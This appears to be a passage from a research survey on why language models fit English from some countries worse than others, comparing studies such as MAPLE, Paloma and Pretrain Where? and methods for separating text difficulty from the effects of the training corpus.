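A rough approach is to see which kinds of text many models predict poorly. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models on different corpora and ordered the kinds of text in their benchmark by the models' median perplexity. They wrote that this order "gives some sense of the intrinsic difficulty". They could then look for models that did unexpectedly well or badly on a particular kind of text. The method works when the corpora have different weaknesses. If all six corpora lack Filipino English, its median perplexity will be high however predictable it is, and the shared gap in the data will be mistaken for intrinsic difficulty.

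*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings (2025)* uses the lowest loss instead of the median. Divergence can't be negative, so the best model's average loss on a large text is an upper bound on the text's entropy. That bound was about 0.71 bits per byte for the study's text. The bound is close to the true entropy only if at least one model fits the population well, which is in doubt for India. In the earlier example, the bounds are 3.2 for population A and 3.6 for B, but they don't prove that B is harder, because B's entropy could be 2.9 if both models fit it badly.

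Another approach is to use texts that are equally difficult to predict. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) gave all its corpora the same overall entropy, so that any difference in loss had to come from how well the models had learned them. That requires control over how the text is generated, which nobody has over tweets. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* used translations, which should contain the same information in each language. Some researchers have done something similar within English by testing models on paired American and British sentences.

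The most direct way to test whether Indian tweets are intrinsically harder to predict than American ones would be to have Indians guess the next word in Indian tweets and Americans in American ones. If the Indians guessed as well as the Americans, intrinsic difficulty would be a poor explanation for the models' gap. Alternatively, someone could take the model trained on artificial data and give it equal amounts of tweets from each country. Neither test seems to have been done for geographic populations.

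### Can shared difficulty explain the whole map?

The models fit tweets from many countries where people learn English as a foreign language better than they fit tweets from India or the Philippines. This may be partly because learners use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which would make their tweets more predictable for any model.

Language mixing and imperfect English are less able to explain other parts of the map. Both models fit Britain clearly better than Australia, but most people in both countries speak English at home, so the two should score about the same if either explanation were right. A simpler explanation is that Australian text makes up a smaller share of the corpora, although shorter Australian tweets could also explain the gap. By the same reasoning, Mexico should fit worse because most people there speak Spanish, but BLOOM's map puts it in the best-fitting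 group. Tourists and Americans living in Mexico might account for that, or Mexican writers might use an English close to the American kind.

Grammar alone probably doesn't make one variety of English much less predictable than another. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* finds that differences in entropy between languages largely reflect how they are written, such as how long their words are, rather than how hard they are to learn. It also cites evidence that spoken languages convey information at nearly the same rate. If separate languages are that similar, large differences in entropy between dialects of one language would be surprising. But this argument is about whole languages, and tweets from two cities can differ in more than dialect.

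Pan and colleagues' rewritten exam questions give stronger evidence that misfit alone can be large. Their program's Indian English rules raised average perplexity on science questions about tenfold, or roughly 2.35 nats per token. A program that applies fixed rules can't add entropy to a text. If it also chooses at random whether to apply a rule, each choice adds at most 0.69 nats, and only where the rule could apply. For a perfect model of the program's output, the new questions would therefore be only a little harder to predict than the originals, so nearly all of the increase must be divergence. Indians don't write like the program, so this doesn't measure the misfit for real tweets, but it shows that a web-trained model can fit some of the grammar of Indian English very badly.

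Pakistan is the clearest case that shared difficulty can't explain. OPT fits Pakistan better than it fits France, Japan or the Netherlands, while BLOOM fits it worse than all three. Standardizing never changes the order of a model's scores, so some difference between the models must have caused the change in order.

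## What happens when only the training corpus is changed?

It is unclear how much the corpora of OPT and BLOOM differ in where their English came from, because the developers did not choose them to test anything about geography. Researchers who train their own models can make that difference as large as they like. The most direct experiment of this kind is *MAPLE*, in which Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on English news from one continent at a time and tested each on news from every continent in the study.

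### How well does each continent's model fit the others?

The articles come from the News on the Web corpus, which records each article's country. Some countries had too little text for a model of their own, so the researchers grouped 17 countries into four continents.

| Group | Countries | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania | 4 million |
| America | United States, Canada, Jamaica | 10 million |
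| Asia | India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Philippines | 7.5 million |
| Europe | United Kingdom, Ireland | 5.6 million |

In the country table for OPT and BLOOM, the models fit the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Ireland best, and India, the Philippines and Malaysia worst.

All the models use the Llama 3.2 architecture, with either 0.5 billion or 1 billion parameters. They share a tokenizer, a random seed and the main training settings, and each was trained on 41.9 billion tokens. The researchers measured perplexity on 1,000 held-out articles from each continent.

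They mainly wanted to know whether a model adapts better to different places if every article begins with its web address, country and continent, so they trained each model with and without these tags. The perplexities below are for the 1-billion-parameter models trained without tags, as language models usually are.

| Trained on | Tested on Africa | Tested on America | Tested on Asia | Tested on Europe |
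|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10.49 | 26.24 | 24.78 | 26.61 |
| America | 15.06 | 8.98 | 13.07 | 14.31 |
| Asia | 15.59 | 15.75 | 8.29 | 17.98 |
| Europe | 17.30 | 15.97 | 16.91 | 9.32 |

Every model fits its own continent's news best. On each continent's articles, even the best model from another continent has a perplexity at least 43% higher than the local model's. The American model's perplexity is 46% higher on Asian news than on American news, a skew like that of OPT and BLOOM. The Asian model, which differs only in its training corpus, has the opposite skew, with a perplexity 90% higher on American news than on Asian news.

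The scores of the four models in the grid also follow different patterns across the rest of the world. The correlations between pairs of rows range from −0.59 to 0.04, whereas OPT's and BLOOM's scores correlate at 0.90 across countries. Each correlation in the grid is based on only four continents, so none means much on its own, but all are far below 0.90.

### How can a grid separate the text from the corpus?

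The gap in how well a single model fits text from two regions reflects both the difficulty of the text and the effect of the training corpus. A grid with one row per training corpus can separate the two, because every row uses the same articles.

The American and Asian models are the simplest case. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the American model's loss is ln 13.07 − ln 8.98 = 0.375 higher on Asian news than on American news. For the Asian model, the difference is ln 8.29 − ln 15.75 = −0.642. If the gap came entirely from the difficulty of the articles, it would be the same in both models. If it came entirely from the corpus, and each model had the same advantage on news from its own region, the two gaps would be equal in size and opposite in sign.

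The real gaps are in between. Their average, −0.133, is the part the two models share, and its negative sign means that the Asian articles are slightly easier for this pair of models. Each model departs from that average by 0.509. This part depends on the corpus, and it is almost four times as large as the shared part.

For the whole grid, the calculation compares each cell with what its row and column would predict:

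expected perplexity = row average × column average / overall average

The averages here are geometric means, computed by averaging the losses and taking the exponential. A row's average is high if the model predicts everything badly, and a column's is high if all the models predict that continent's news badly. The African model's row averages 20.6, the African news column averages 14.4, and the whole grid averages 15.1. These averages give an expected perplexity of 20.6 × 14.4 / 15.1 = 19.6 for the African model on African news, but the actual perplexity is 10.5.

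| Continent | Column average | Row average | Expected at home | Actual at home | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 14.4 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 10.5 | −47% |
| America | 15.6 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 9.0 | −31% |
| Asia | 14.6 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 8.3 | −38% |
| Europe | 15.9 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 9.3 | −39% |

The column averages are close together. The article's continent alone accounts for 1.5% of the variance in loss across the grid, and the model's training continent alone accounts for 29%. The other 70% depends on the combination of the two, mostly on whether they match.

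A column average is only a rough measure of difficulty, because it also depends on which models are in the grid. Without the African model, the average perplexity on African news rises from 14.4 to 16.0, while the averages for the other three continents fall to between 12.2 and 13.4. African news goes from the easiest in the grid to the hardest, although the articles are the same. Researchers who had only the other three models could easily have concluded that African news is inherently harder to predict.

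Anyone interpreting the shared skew of OPT and BLOOM may be in that position, since the widely used corpora may all lack Filipino English.

The lowest perplexity in each column is a better guide to difficulty, because it sets an upper limit on how unpredictable the articles can be. That limit is lowest for Asia, at 8.29. So there is no sign that English news from South and Southeast Asia is inherently hard to predict, even though OPT and BLOOM fit these regions worst.

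The tokenizer could distort this comparison a little if it splits Indian or Malaysian names into more pieces than American ones. This doesn't affect comparisons within a column, because every model in the column scores the same tokens.

### Why does the African model do so badly elsewhere?

The African model's perplexity is about 25 or more on every other continent's news, far above any other model's. Transfer in the opposite direction works much better. The American model's perplexity on African news is 15.06, compared with 26.24 for the African model on American news.

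Mukherjee and colleagues looked for an explanation in samples of 20,000 articles. The African articles were shorter, averaging 243 tokens compared with 254 to 341 for the other continents, and shared few names of people, places and organizations with the other continents' articles. They were also less varied, as one broad theme, development and society, covered 76% of them, compared with 57% to 63% of the articles from other continents.

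Repetition is another likely cause. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, but the amount of distinct text varied. At 243 tokens each, the 4 million articles in the African corpus contain about a billion tokens, so the African model would have gone through them roughly 43 times. By the same estimate, the American model went through its corpus 12 to 17 times. A model trained on the same articles this many times may memorize them instead of learning patterns that apply to new text.

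The results for the smaller models fit this explanation. Going from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters improved the American, Asian and European models on every continent's news. The African model's perplexity fell slightly on African news, from 10.63 to 10.49, but rose on every other continent's. On American news, for example, it rose from 23.58 to 26.24. One would expect this if the larger model had memorized more of a small corpus.

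So the grid doesn't show that African English is a poor basis for predicting other kinds of English. A fairer test would limit every continent to 4 million articles. That limit might also weaken the American model, which has the best row average and the largest corpus.

### What happens when one continent is missing?

Real training corpora include text from more than one continent, so Mukherjee and colleagues also trained global models on text from all four. With tags, the global models performed nearly as well as each single-continent model on news from that continent, even though they were trained on much less text from there.

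One possible reason is that a mixed model can infer where an article comes from. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess an article's continent from the model's internal numbers at the end of the headline. For a global model without tags, the classifier was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also named the correct country 52% of the time. A model that can recognize a Kenyan headline can presumably adjust its predictions for the rest of the article.

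The researchers then left out one continent at a time and filled the gap with more text from the other three. Perplexity rose on both the missing continent's news and the combined test set. The paper plots these increases as curves on a scale that goes up to 6 points, but does not give their values. Tags did not make up for the missing text, apparently because labeling an article as Kenyan helps little if the model was not trained on any Kenyan articles.

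Leaving out American news usually did the least damage. To find out why, the researchers grouped the test articles into four clusters, based on how the model trained without American news represented them. They found the continents broadly mixed and concluded that the remaining text still covered much of what American articles contain. By their counts, 56% of American and 49% of European articles fell into the same cluster, while 56% of African and 51% of Asian articles fell into another.

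American news doesn't seem to be especially easy for models trained on text from other continents. In the grid, the Asian and European models both have perplexities of nearly 16 on American news, about the same as the average for foreign models on African news. This gives little support to the idea that a model can fit America fairly well with few American articles in its corpus because other countries' newspapers cover a lot of American subjects. Such coverage might still be part of the reason OPT and BLOOM fit the United States so well, since text from three continents together may cover American news better than text from any one of them.

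### How far do the news results carry over?

*MAPLE* used one random seed throughout, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs. This matters mainly for small differences, such as the Asian model's apparent lead over the European one on American news (15.75 against 15.97), and hardly at all for the home advantage, which is at least 4.5 points of perplexity in every column. A 1-billion-parameter run took five days on four A100 graphics processors, so repeating the four runs in the grid with two more seeds would take about 40 days on the same machine.

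News is also edited, often to a house style, so an Indian newspaper probably contains fewer distinctively Indian constructions than an Indian teenager's tweets. The home advantage may therefore come largely from names and events. A model trained on Nigerian news will have learned the name of the governor of Lagos State, which helps it predict the next article about Lagos, whatever kind of English the article is in. The same training might help it much less with Nigerian tweets about family or money.

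Newspapers also reprint agency stories. If near-copies of some test articles remained in the same continent's training text, they would lower the home perplexities for a reason unrelated to regional English.

The continents are crude units as well. "America" means the United States, Canada and Jamaica, but not Mexico or Brazil, and "Europe" means only Britain and Ireland. Pakistan, where OPT and BLOOM disagree most, is in the same group as the Philippines and Hong Kong, so the grid can't help explain that disagreement.

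Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment differs from the OPT and BLOOM comparison most in its corpora, each of which contains news from only one continent. That makes the effect of geography as visible as possible, but it doesn't tell us how much a smaller shift would matter, such as from 50% American text to 55%. The experiment shows that the geography of a corpus can create, remove or reverse a skew in news, but it can't show that geography created the skew that Dunn and colleagues found in tweets.

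### Do widely used corpora produce different skews?

For their benchmark, Paloma, Magnusson and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with corpora that developers use. They trained six 1-billion-parameter models, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus.

| Corpus | Where its text comes from |
|---|---|
| C4 | One Common Crawl snapshot, from April 2019 |
| mC4-EN | The English pages from 71 snapshots |
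| RefinedWeb | All snapshots up to June 2023, with stricter filtering |
| The Pile | 22 sources, many of them not from a web crawl |
| RedPajama | 7 sources, chosen to imitate the corpus of the first Llama models |
| Dolma | A mixture of sources that developers commonly use |

The researchers controlled more than most studies do. All six models use the same tokenizer, and the training program fed them text in a fixed shuffled order. Because a model trained on a test passage will seem to fit it better than it really does, the researchers first removed any document that shared a paragraph with the test texts. This removed 2.8% of the documents in The Pile and less than 1% of those in the other corpora.

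The first version of Paloma tested the models on 585 kinds of text. These included tweets in African American English and white-aligned English, as well as English from Canada, East Africa, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Jamaica, the Philippines, Singapore and the United States. The regional texts came from the International Corpus of English, which the researchers later dropped from Paloma.

For each source, the paper plots all six models' perplexity on every kind of text, with the kinds ordered by their median perplexity across the models. If the training corpus made no difference to the order, all six lines would rise from left to right. A corpus that changed which texts a model fits best would make that model's line jump up and down. A difference in height alone wouldn't count as a change in skew.

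The plots show both patterns. The gap between the models trained on RedPajama and The Pile is nearly constant across the 100 largest Reddit forums in the Dolma corpus. On pages from C4's 100 largest websites, the mC4-EN model departs irregularly from the common order. Most such departures come from models trained only on Common Crawl text. The main exception is the model trained on The Pile, which does unexpectedly well on some types of scientific papers and computer code.

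The paper's main discussion doesn't mention any change in the ranking of the nine regions, or in the gap between the two kinds of tweets, when the corpus changed. This is only weak evidence that any changes were small, because the researchers were describing hundreds of kinds of text and had no particular reason to single out India or Singapore.

Even if all six models ranked the regions in the same order, the difficulty of the text might not be the reason. All six training corpora rely at least partly on web crawls, and nobody chose them to differ in geography. Paloma's six models may therefore all be rather like *MAPLE*'s American one. Their median perplexity would then be a poor guide to how difficult the text is, just as the perplexities of three of *MAPLE*'s four models would have been for African news.

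### What did Paloma find where the corpora really differed?

Models did very badly on kinds of text that were almost absent from their training corpora. Two of the models trained only on Common Crawl, the RefinedWeb and mC4-EN models, had perplexities above 10,000 on chat logs from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system. The C4 model had a perplexity of 8,056 on scientific papers that included their formatting code. Perplexities on most of the other texts in the same collection were in the low tens. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that these models had seen too little text that isn't ordinary prose, or that a single set of filters had removed it all.

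More training did not always help, either. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 kinds of text and the mC4-EN model on 43, while all the other models together got worse in only six cases. One of those 43 involves discussions of dating and sexuality, and the researchers think a content filter may have blocked words that are common there. If so, filtering out some of a community's vocabulary was enough to change how well the model fits that community, and the same could happen to a national or regional variety of English.

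Regional English is a less extreme case. An Indian newspaper article shares most of its words and grammar with an American one, so a model trained on little Indian English can still predict much of it. Perplexity on Indian English is therefore unlikely to reach 10,000, and a smaller corpus effect would be harder to see in a plot.

The RedPajama results show the risk of reading too much into one run. The model's perplexity often jumped at the last measurement, and it rose far more on the tweets than on most other text. The corpus hadn't changed at that point. The researchers think the jump occurred because the model had only just recovered from a small disturbance in training. A similar accident could explain the unusual skew of BLOOM 560M.

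### Does a model always work best where its data came from?

A similar experiment with satellite images contradicts the rule that *MAPLE*'s results seem to support, that training a model on data from a place makes it work well there. In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) built seven collections of about 700,000 images each. Six each contain random locations on a single continent, and the seventh is a global mixture that draws equally from all six.

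The researchers pretrained the same network, SatMAE, separately on each collection. The training program hides three-quarters of every image and adjusts the network to reconstruct the missing parts, much as a language model learns to predict missing words. They then tested how useful the networks were for other tasks, such as recognizing whether an image contains a solar farm or an amusement park. In one test they kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. In another they retrained the whole network on up to 5,000 labelled images.

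The table gives the share of images that each network classified correctly in a worldwide test. The last column shows how well the fixed network predicts population density, where 1 is perfect.

| Pretraining images | Accuracy, network fixed | Accuracy, network retrained | Population density (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33% | 66% | 0.23 |
| North America | 32% | 63% | 0.22 |
| South America | 27% | 62% | 0.20 |
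| Asia | 27% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Global mixture | 23% | 54% | 0.17 |
| Oceania | 23% | 46% | 0.14 |
| Africa | 15% | 30% | 0.08 |
| None | 12% | 22% | 0.03 |

With the network fixed, the European images led to more than twice the accuracy of the African ones. The gap shrank with more labelled data, but after retraining on 700,000 labelled images instead of 5,000, the best and worst networks were still more than 10 percentage points apart.

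The researchers did not find a general home advantage. When they tested the networks on each continent's images separately, the ranking was nearly the same everywhere. The European network did better than the South American network on South American images, and better than Oceania's network on images from Oceania. Only the North American network beat the European one on images from its own continent.

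Kaur and colleagues also found that every network scored highest on African images and lowest on European ones. So the European images, which were the best to train on, were also the hardest to be tested on, while the African images were the worst to train on and the easiest to be tested on. In a grid like *MAPLE*'s, scores would differ between rows and between columns, but the diagonal would hardly stand out.

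The differences between columns may partly come from how the researchers built the tests. Each continent's test used the 20 most common categories in its images, and these may be easier to tell apart for some continents than for others. A model may therefore score higher on Africa than on other continents without fitting Africa better.

### Why would European images be the most useful?

The researchers compared several possible explanations across ten collections, seven of their own and three published by others. Having images from many continents correlated only weakly with average performance (0.42), as did having many natural environments (0.43) or many types of land cover (0.30). With ten collections, chance could easily produce correlations of that size. The amount of variation inside each image correlated much more strongly with average performance (0.84).

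The researchers measured this variation by sorting the pixels of each image into 100 levels of brightness, separately for each band of light that the satellite records. They then calculated the entropy as for text, using the share of pixels at each level instead of the probability of each word. The entropy is 0 if all the pixels are equally bright and rises as they spread over more levels. The average was 2.46 for the European images, 2.30 for the Asian ones, 2.13 for Oceania and 1.61 for Africa. With natural logarithms, the European figure is equivalent to about 12 equally common levels of brightness and the African one to about 5. A random patch of Europe is more likely to include fields, roads, woods and roofs than a patch of the Sahara, which may contain little but sand.

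This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't create collections that differ only in entropy. A good test would be to train one network on the most varied African images and another on the least varied European ones. The advantage of European data is also uncertain. *Pretrain Where?* cites earlier work by four of the same researchers in which balanced collections often beat collections from one region.

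### Why do the news and satellite results differ?

In both experiments, the models pretrained on African data did worst overall, and the researchers point to a lack of variety in that data. But *MAPLE*'s African model still fits African news far better than any other model, while the African satellite network has no such advantage.

The difference may come from how much of what a model learns in one place applies elsewhere. Edges, river bends and street grids look similar on every continent, so a network that learns them from European images can use them in Africa. The name of a Kenyan minister, by contrast, doesn't help a model with Canadian news and can't be learned from it.

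The experiments also measured different things. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how well each model predicted new text directly after pretraining. Kaur and colleagues first trained every network on labelled images for the task, and for the tests on separate continents, those images came from the continent being tested. A network pretrained on European images could therefore learn something about South America before being tested there. This may have hidden an advantage that networks pretrained on local images had at the end of pretraining.

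The closest equivalent to perplexity would be each network's accuracy in reconstructing the hidden parts of new images from each continent. If the South American network reconstructed South American images best, the two studies' findings would agree about pretraining and differ only about what happens afterwards.

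## Do model size and the frequency of a place in the corpus account for the skew?

Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model on news from a single continent, which developers of general models don't do. If a shortage of text causes a poor fit in models trained on ordinary corpora, those models should handle a place better the more often it appears in the corpus. A larger model trained on the same corpus should also keep the skew, because it faces the same shortage.

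The second prediction is a weak test because a skew that persists in larger models could come from intrinsic difficulty as easily as from the corpus.

### Do models locate often-mentioned countries better?

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, tested both predictions on knowledge of where places are. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to read one piece of information out of a model's internal numbers. For each of 39,504 place names, they gave the model the question "Where is X in the world?" and saved the numbers that the network computed at the last token of the name. The probe estimates the latitude as a weighted sum of those numbers:

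latitude = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The h's are the model's internal numbers. The researchers fitted the weights (the w's and b) on 80% of the places, with separate weights for longitude, and measured the error on the other 20%. If the probe can locate places it was not fitted on, the model must have learned something about their location from its training text.

Even tiny models produced a recognizable map of the world, and larger models did better in every family, including OPT, Pythia and Llama 2. The improvement might have come from larger networks giving the probe more numbers to work with, so the researchers lengthened each model's list of numbers by repeating it, which adds no information. This made the probes slightly worse. Two multilingual models, XLM-R and mGPT, did worse than comparable models, although their corpora probably covered more of the world.

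For the Pythia models, the researchers could also search the training corpus, the Pile. They found 15 million matches for country names in 3.5 million samples. They didn't count the names of the places themselves because some are ambiguous, such as Fully, a town in Switzerland. Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries that were named more often, but the correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it was not statistically significant.

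The correlation may be weak partly because every place in a country gets the same count, so New York and a village in Nebraska are treated as equally frequent. The probe may also add errors. A probe that had found nothing useful would put every place at the average coordinates of the places it was fitted on, so its error would be much larger for New Zealand than for Italy, which is closer to that average. The actual errors were large in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and small at the latitudes of Europe and North America.

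A place's population had no correlation with the error, much as Dunn and colleagues found no clear link between a country's population and its perplexity. Population could be a poor predictor even if mentions affect accuracy. A country's population has a correlation of 0.52 with how often its name appears in the Pile sample. If population affected accuracy only through mentions, and mentions correlated with the error at −0.2, the correlation between population and error would be about 0.52 × −0.2, or −0.10.

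### How can inequality rise while the pattern stays the same?

As the Pythia models grew, their errors fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents did not clearly shrink. Inequality between countries went up. Godey and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × N × Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here the x's are the errors for N countries. The coefficient is 0 if all the errors are equal and approaches 1 if a single country has nearly all the error. (The paper's printed formula leaves out the 2, which doubles every value but doesn't affect whether the coefficient rises.)

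Suppose a small model has errors of 10 and 6 for two countries. Comparing each country with itself and with the other gives differences of 0, 4, 4 and 0, which add up to 8. Dividing by 2 × 2 × 16, or 64, gives a coefficient of 0.125. A larger model cuts both errors by 5, to 5 and 1.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error for country A | 10 | 5 |
| Error for country B | 6 | 1 |
| Gap | 4 | 4 |
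| Gini coefficient | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| Standardized errors | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |

The gap is unchanged, but the Gini coefficient has more than doubled because the error fell by 83% in the country that started with the smaller error and by only 50% in the other. If both errors had halved, to 5 and 3, the coefficient would have stayed at 0.125 and the gap would have shrunk.

The last row of the table resolves an apparent conflict with the study of OPT and BLOOM, in which OPT models of different sizes had nearly the same standardized scores. Those scores would not show a rise in the Gini coefficient like the one in this example, so both findings can be true of the same models. The two studies also measured different abilities, and a model could become more unequal at locating towns but not at predicting tweets.

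For predicting text, Magnusson and colleagues looked at how quickly different kinds of text benefit from a larger model. They compared Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters using this measure:

rate of improvement = ln(smaller model's loss / larger model's loss) / log₁₀(larger size / smaller size)

Loss fell on every kind of text as models grew, but it typically fell 2.02 times as fast on the most improved kind as on the least improved. For comparison, if a tenfold increase in size cut the loss from 4.0 to 3.6 on one kind of text and from 4.0 to 3.2 on another, the rates would be 0.105 and 0.223, a ratio of about 2.1. Longer training had a similar effect in the researchers' own six models. From 20 billion to 150 billion tokens, the typical ratio was 1.57, or 1.94 without the C4 and mC4-EN models, which had got worse on many kinds of text.

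A model can improve slowly on a text because it already predicts that text well, not because the text was neglected. In one comparison, the model improved least on a set of mathematics problems, perhaps because it had little left to learn about them. It still predicted them better than the text on which it improved most. If models improved more slowly on American tweets than on Indian ones, the reason might likewise be that they already predicted the American tweets almost as well as possible.

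Larger models don't predict every word better. On a collection of American tweets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on about 32% of the vocabulary, a larger share than on any other source. For these words, the smaller model did better in 77.6% of cases on tweets in African American English and in 71.3% on tweets in white-aligned English. So the extra parameters helped slightly less with African American English, at least for this part of the vocabulary.

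### Does frequency predict what a model knows about a country?

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced a model's output back to its training text. They chose OLMo-7B because its corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable. They had the model complete sentences about food and clothing for 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They sampled 300 completions per culture for each topic and used another model to pick out the items mentioned, 2,370 different foods and 1,002 items of clothing.

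To decide whether the model had memorized that biryani is Indian, for example, they searched Dolma for documents that mention both. A document counted as evidence if the two terms were within 2,048 tokens of each other and it mentioned India at least as often as all other cultures combined. They accepted a somewhat lower share of mentions if the terms were within two sentences of each other. They then calculated a score for each culture:

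contribution score = documents that count as evidence / all documents that mention biryani

They classified a food as memorized for a culture if that culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures for which the model had produced the food. (They used a simpler rule for foods that it had produced for only a few cultures.)

By this test, the model had memorized 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes for at least one culture. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorized items. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the cultures on the two measures, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorized at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45.

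Most of the model's answers were generic. Foods it produced for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken and rice, made up 79% of the responses but 4% of the different foods. Memorized foods made up 42% of the responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to other cultures, for example by describing Koreans as wearing kimonos. The more food-related documents a culture had, the more often its memorized foods appeared in answers about other cultures (correlation 0.72).

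However, part of the main correlation is built into the method. A food can count as memorized for a culture only if enough documents mention the two together, so this is less likely for a culture that appears in few documents, whatever the model writes about it. The classifications do seem to have some validity, since they agreed fairly well with the judgements of 257 people born in eight of the cultures. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on a newer version of OLMo, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.59, but they used only ten cultures.

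Later studies of factual knowledge partly agree. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in OLMo's corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. The relationship appears early in pretraining and then strengthens. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Llama 3 70B answered 54% of questions correctly when both places in the question had names with low perplexity, and 30% when both had names with very high perplexity. The researchers used perplexity as a stand-in for frequency because Llama's corpus isn't public, so this is indirect evidence.

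*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on the world's capitals, using prompts that conflicted with what the models had memorized. Seventeen of them relied on memory more for countries whose names are more common. In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the frequency of the country's name made almost no difference.

The result is very different for obscure facts. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about population and health in Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 20% on Nigeria and 49% to 50% on the other two countries. The three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on Britain and the United States but no more than 29% on Nigeria, so the gap was wider for them than for the average model. But the questions are less independent than they look, because 81 of the Nigerian answers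 come from a single survey report.

An invented example shows how capitals and health statistics could give such different results. Suppose a small model learns a fact only if it appears at least 1,000 times in the corpus, and a large model needs 100 appearances. If every capital appears at least 5,000 times, both models learn them all, and frequency makes no difference. If Britain's fertility rate appears 500 times and Nigeria's 20 times, the small model learns neither and the large model learns only Britain's. The large model then has a gap between the two countries that the small one doesn't, although both trained on the same corpus. The rising inequality in Godey and colleagues' probes may have a similar cause.

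Afolabi and colleagues instead argue that online prominence can't explain the Nigerian gap, because the models are equally accurate about the United States and Britain even though the United States has a much larger presence on the web. That conclusion is too strong, since prominence may matter a lot up to some point and very little beyond it, and Britain could be past that point while Nigeria is not.

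*ListQA* (2026) also found gaps that persisted across model families and sizes. Models did best on facts about South America, North America and Europe, and worst on facts about Africa and Asia. But Godey and colleagues' probes did badly in South America, so models may handle a region well in one test and poorly in another. *ListQA* takes the gaps as a sign that training corpora under-represent Africa and Asia, but it assumes this explanation without testing it.

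### Is text about a place the same as text from it?

Most of these studies count how often a corpus mentions a country, but the population skew in tweets is about how well a model predicts what people in that country write. The table gives examples of how the two can differ.

| | Mentions India | Doesn't mention India |
|---|---|---|
| Written in India | A Delhi newspaper's report on India's budget | A post from Chennai about a broken phone |
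| Written elsewhere | A British guide to visiting Goa | An apple pie recipe from Ohio |

A count of country names measures how often a corpus mentions India, while perplexity on Indian tweets measures how well a model predicts text written by Indians. A corpus full of British travel guides would have a high count for India but might still teach a model little about how Indians write. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of image captions, notes that its country counts reflect references in the text, not where the content came from.

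India is a good example of the difference. In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023) gave models the same number of prompts about each of 67 countries and counted the countries connected with the names in their output. India ranked fourth for GPT-2, which wrote in English, and third for the smallest BLOOM model, which wrote in eight languages, including Hindi and Bengali. Yet India was among the worst-fitting countries in the tweet study, which included the same BLOOM model.

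Models can also answer questions about India well. In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), four of six models scored at least as high on Indian monuments as on American ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, averaged 80 on India, 78 on the United States and 57 on Germany. The pattern is reversed for Nigeria. OPT and BLOOM fit Nigerian tweets about as well as the world average, but the newer models in *NaijaFacts* get few Nigerian statistics right. These comparisons involve different models and tasks, but they suggest that the number of times a place is mentioned is a poor predictor of how well a model will fit its population's writing.

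Perplexity also depends only partly on knowing names. When Magnusson and colleagues added up a Pythia model's loss on pages from 100 websites, roughly half the total came from about 5% of the vocabulary, mostly very common tokens. To predict those tokens well in Indian tweets, a model needs to know how Indians use ordinary words and grammar, and it can't learn that from a British guide to Goa.

Counting text from a place is harder than counting mentions of it. Web addresses can indicate the country, but only 42.7% of the addresses in Mukherjee and colleagues' news corpus contained a country code. Another approach is to look for a population's own variety of English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) did this for African American English and checked what kinds of websites the texts came from. It could match only 5% of the texts to a category, and most of those came from entertainment sites, with content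 such as hip hop lyrics. A corpus with plenty of text in a variety may therefore contain little of its speakers' everyday writing.

### Why is changing the corpus stronger evidence?

Even with a good count of the text from each country, comparing it with a model's perplexity on that country's tweets would only show a correlation. Countries that supply a lot of English text also tend to be rich and have many native speakers, and their tweets might be easier to predict for reasons other than the amount of text.

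A model could appear to know which of two countries is larger just by picking the one its corpus mentions more often. In the corpus of OLMo 2, a newer model family, larger countries tend to appear more often (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so this method would often give the right answer. It would fail on France and Brazil, because the corpus mentions France about three times as often, though Brazil is 15 times the size.

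In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied how often countries appeared in the training text. They trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text plus a small number of worked comparisons. Models trained on ordinary text first went through a phase of picking the country they had seen more often. When the text was selected so that all countries appeared about equally often, this phase was much weaker, and the models learned the right answers sooner. This is evidence that the frequencies caused the habit, since the experiment was meant to change only them. But balancing the countries also changed the topics, for instance by dropping passages about American politics and adding ones about fruit in Madagascar.

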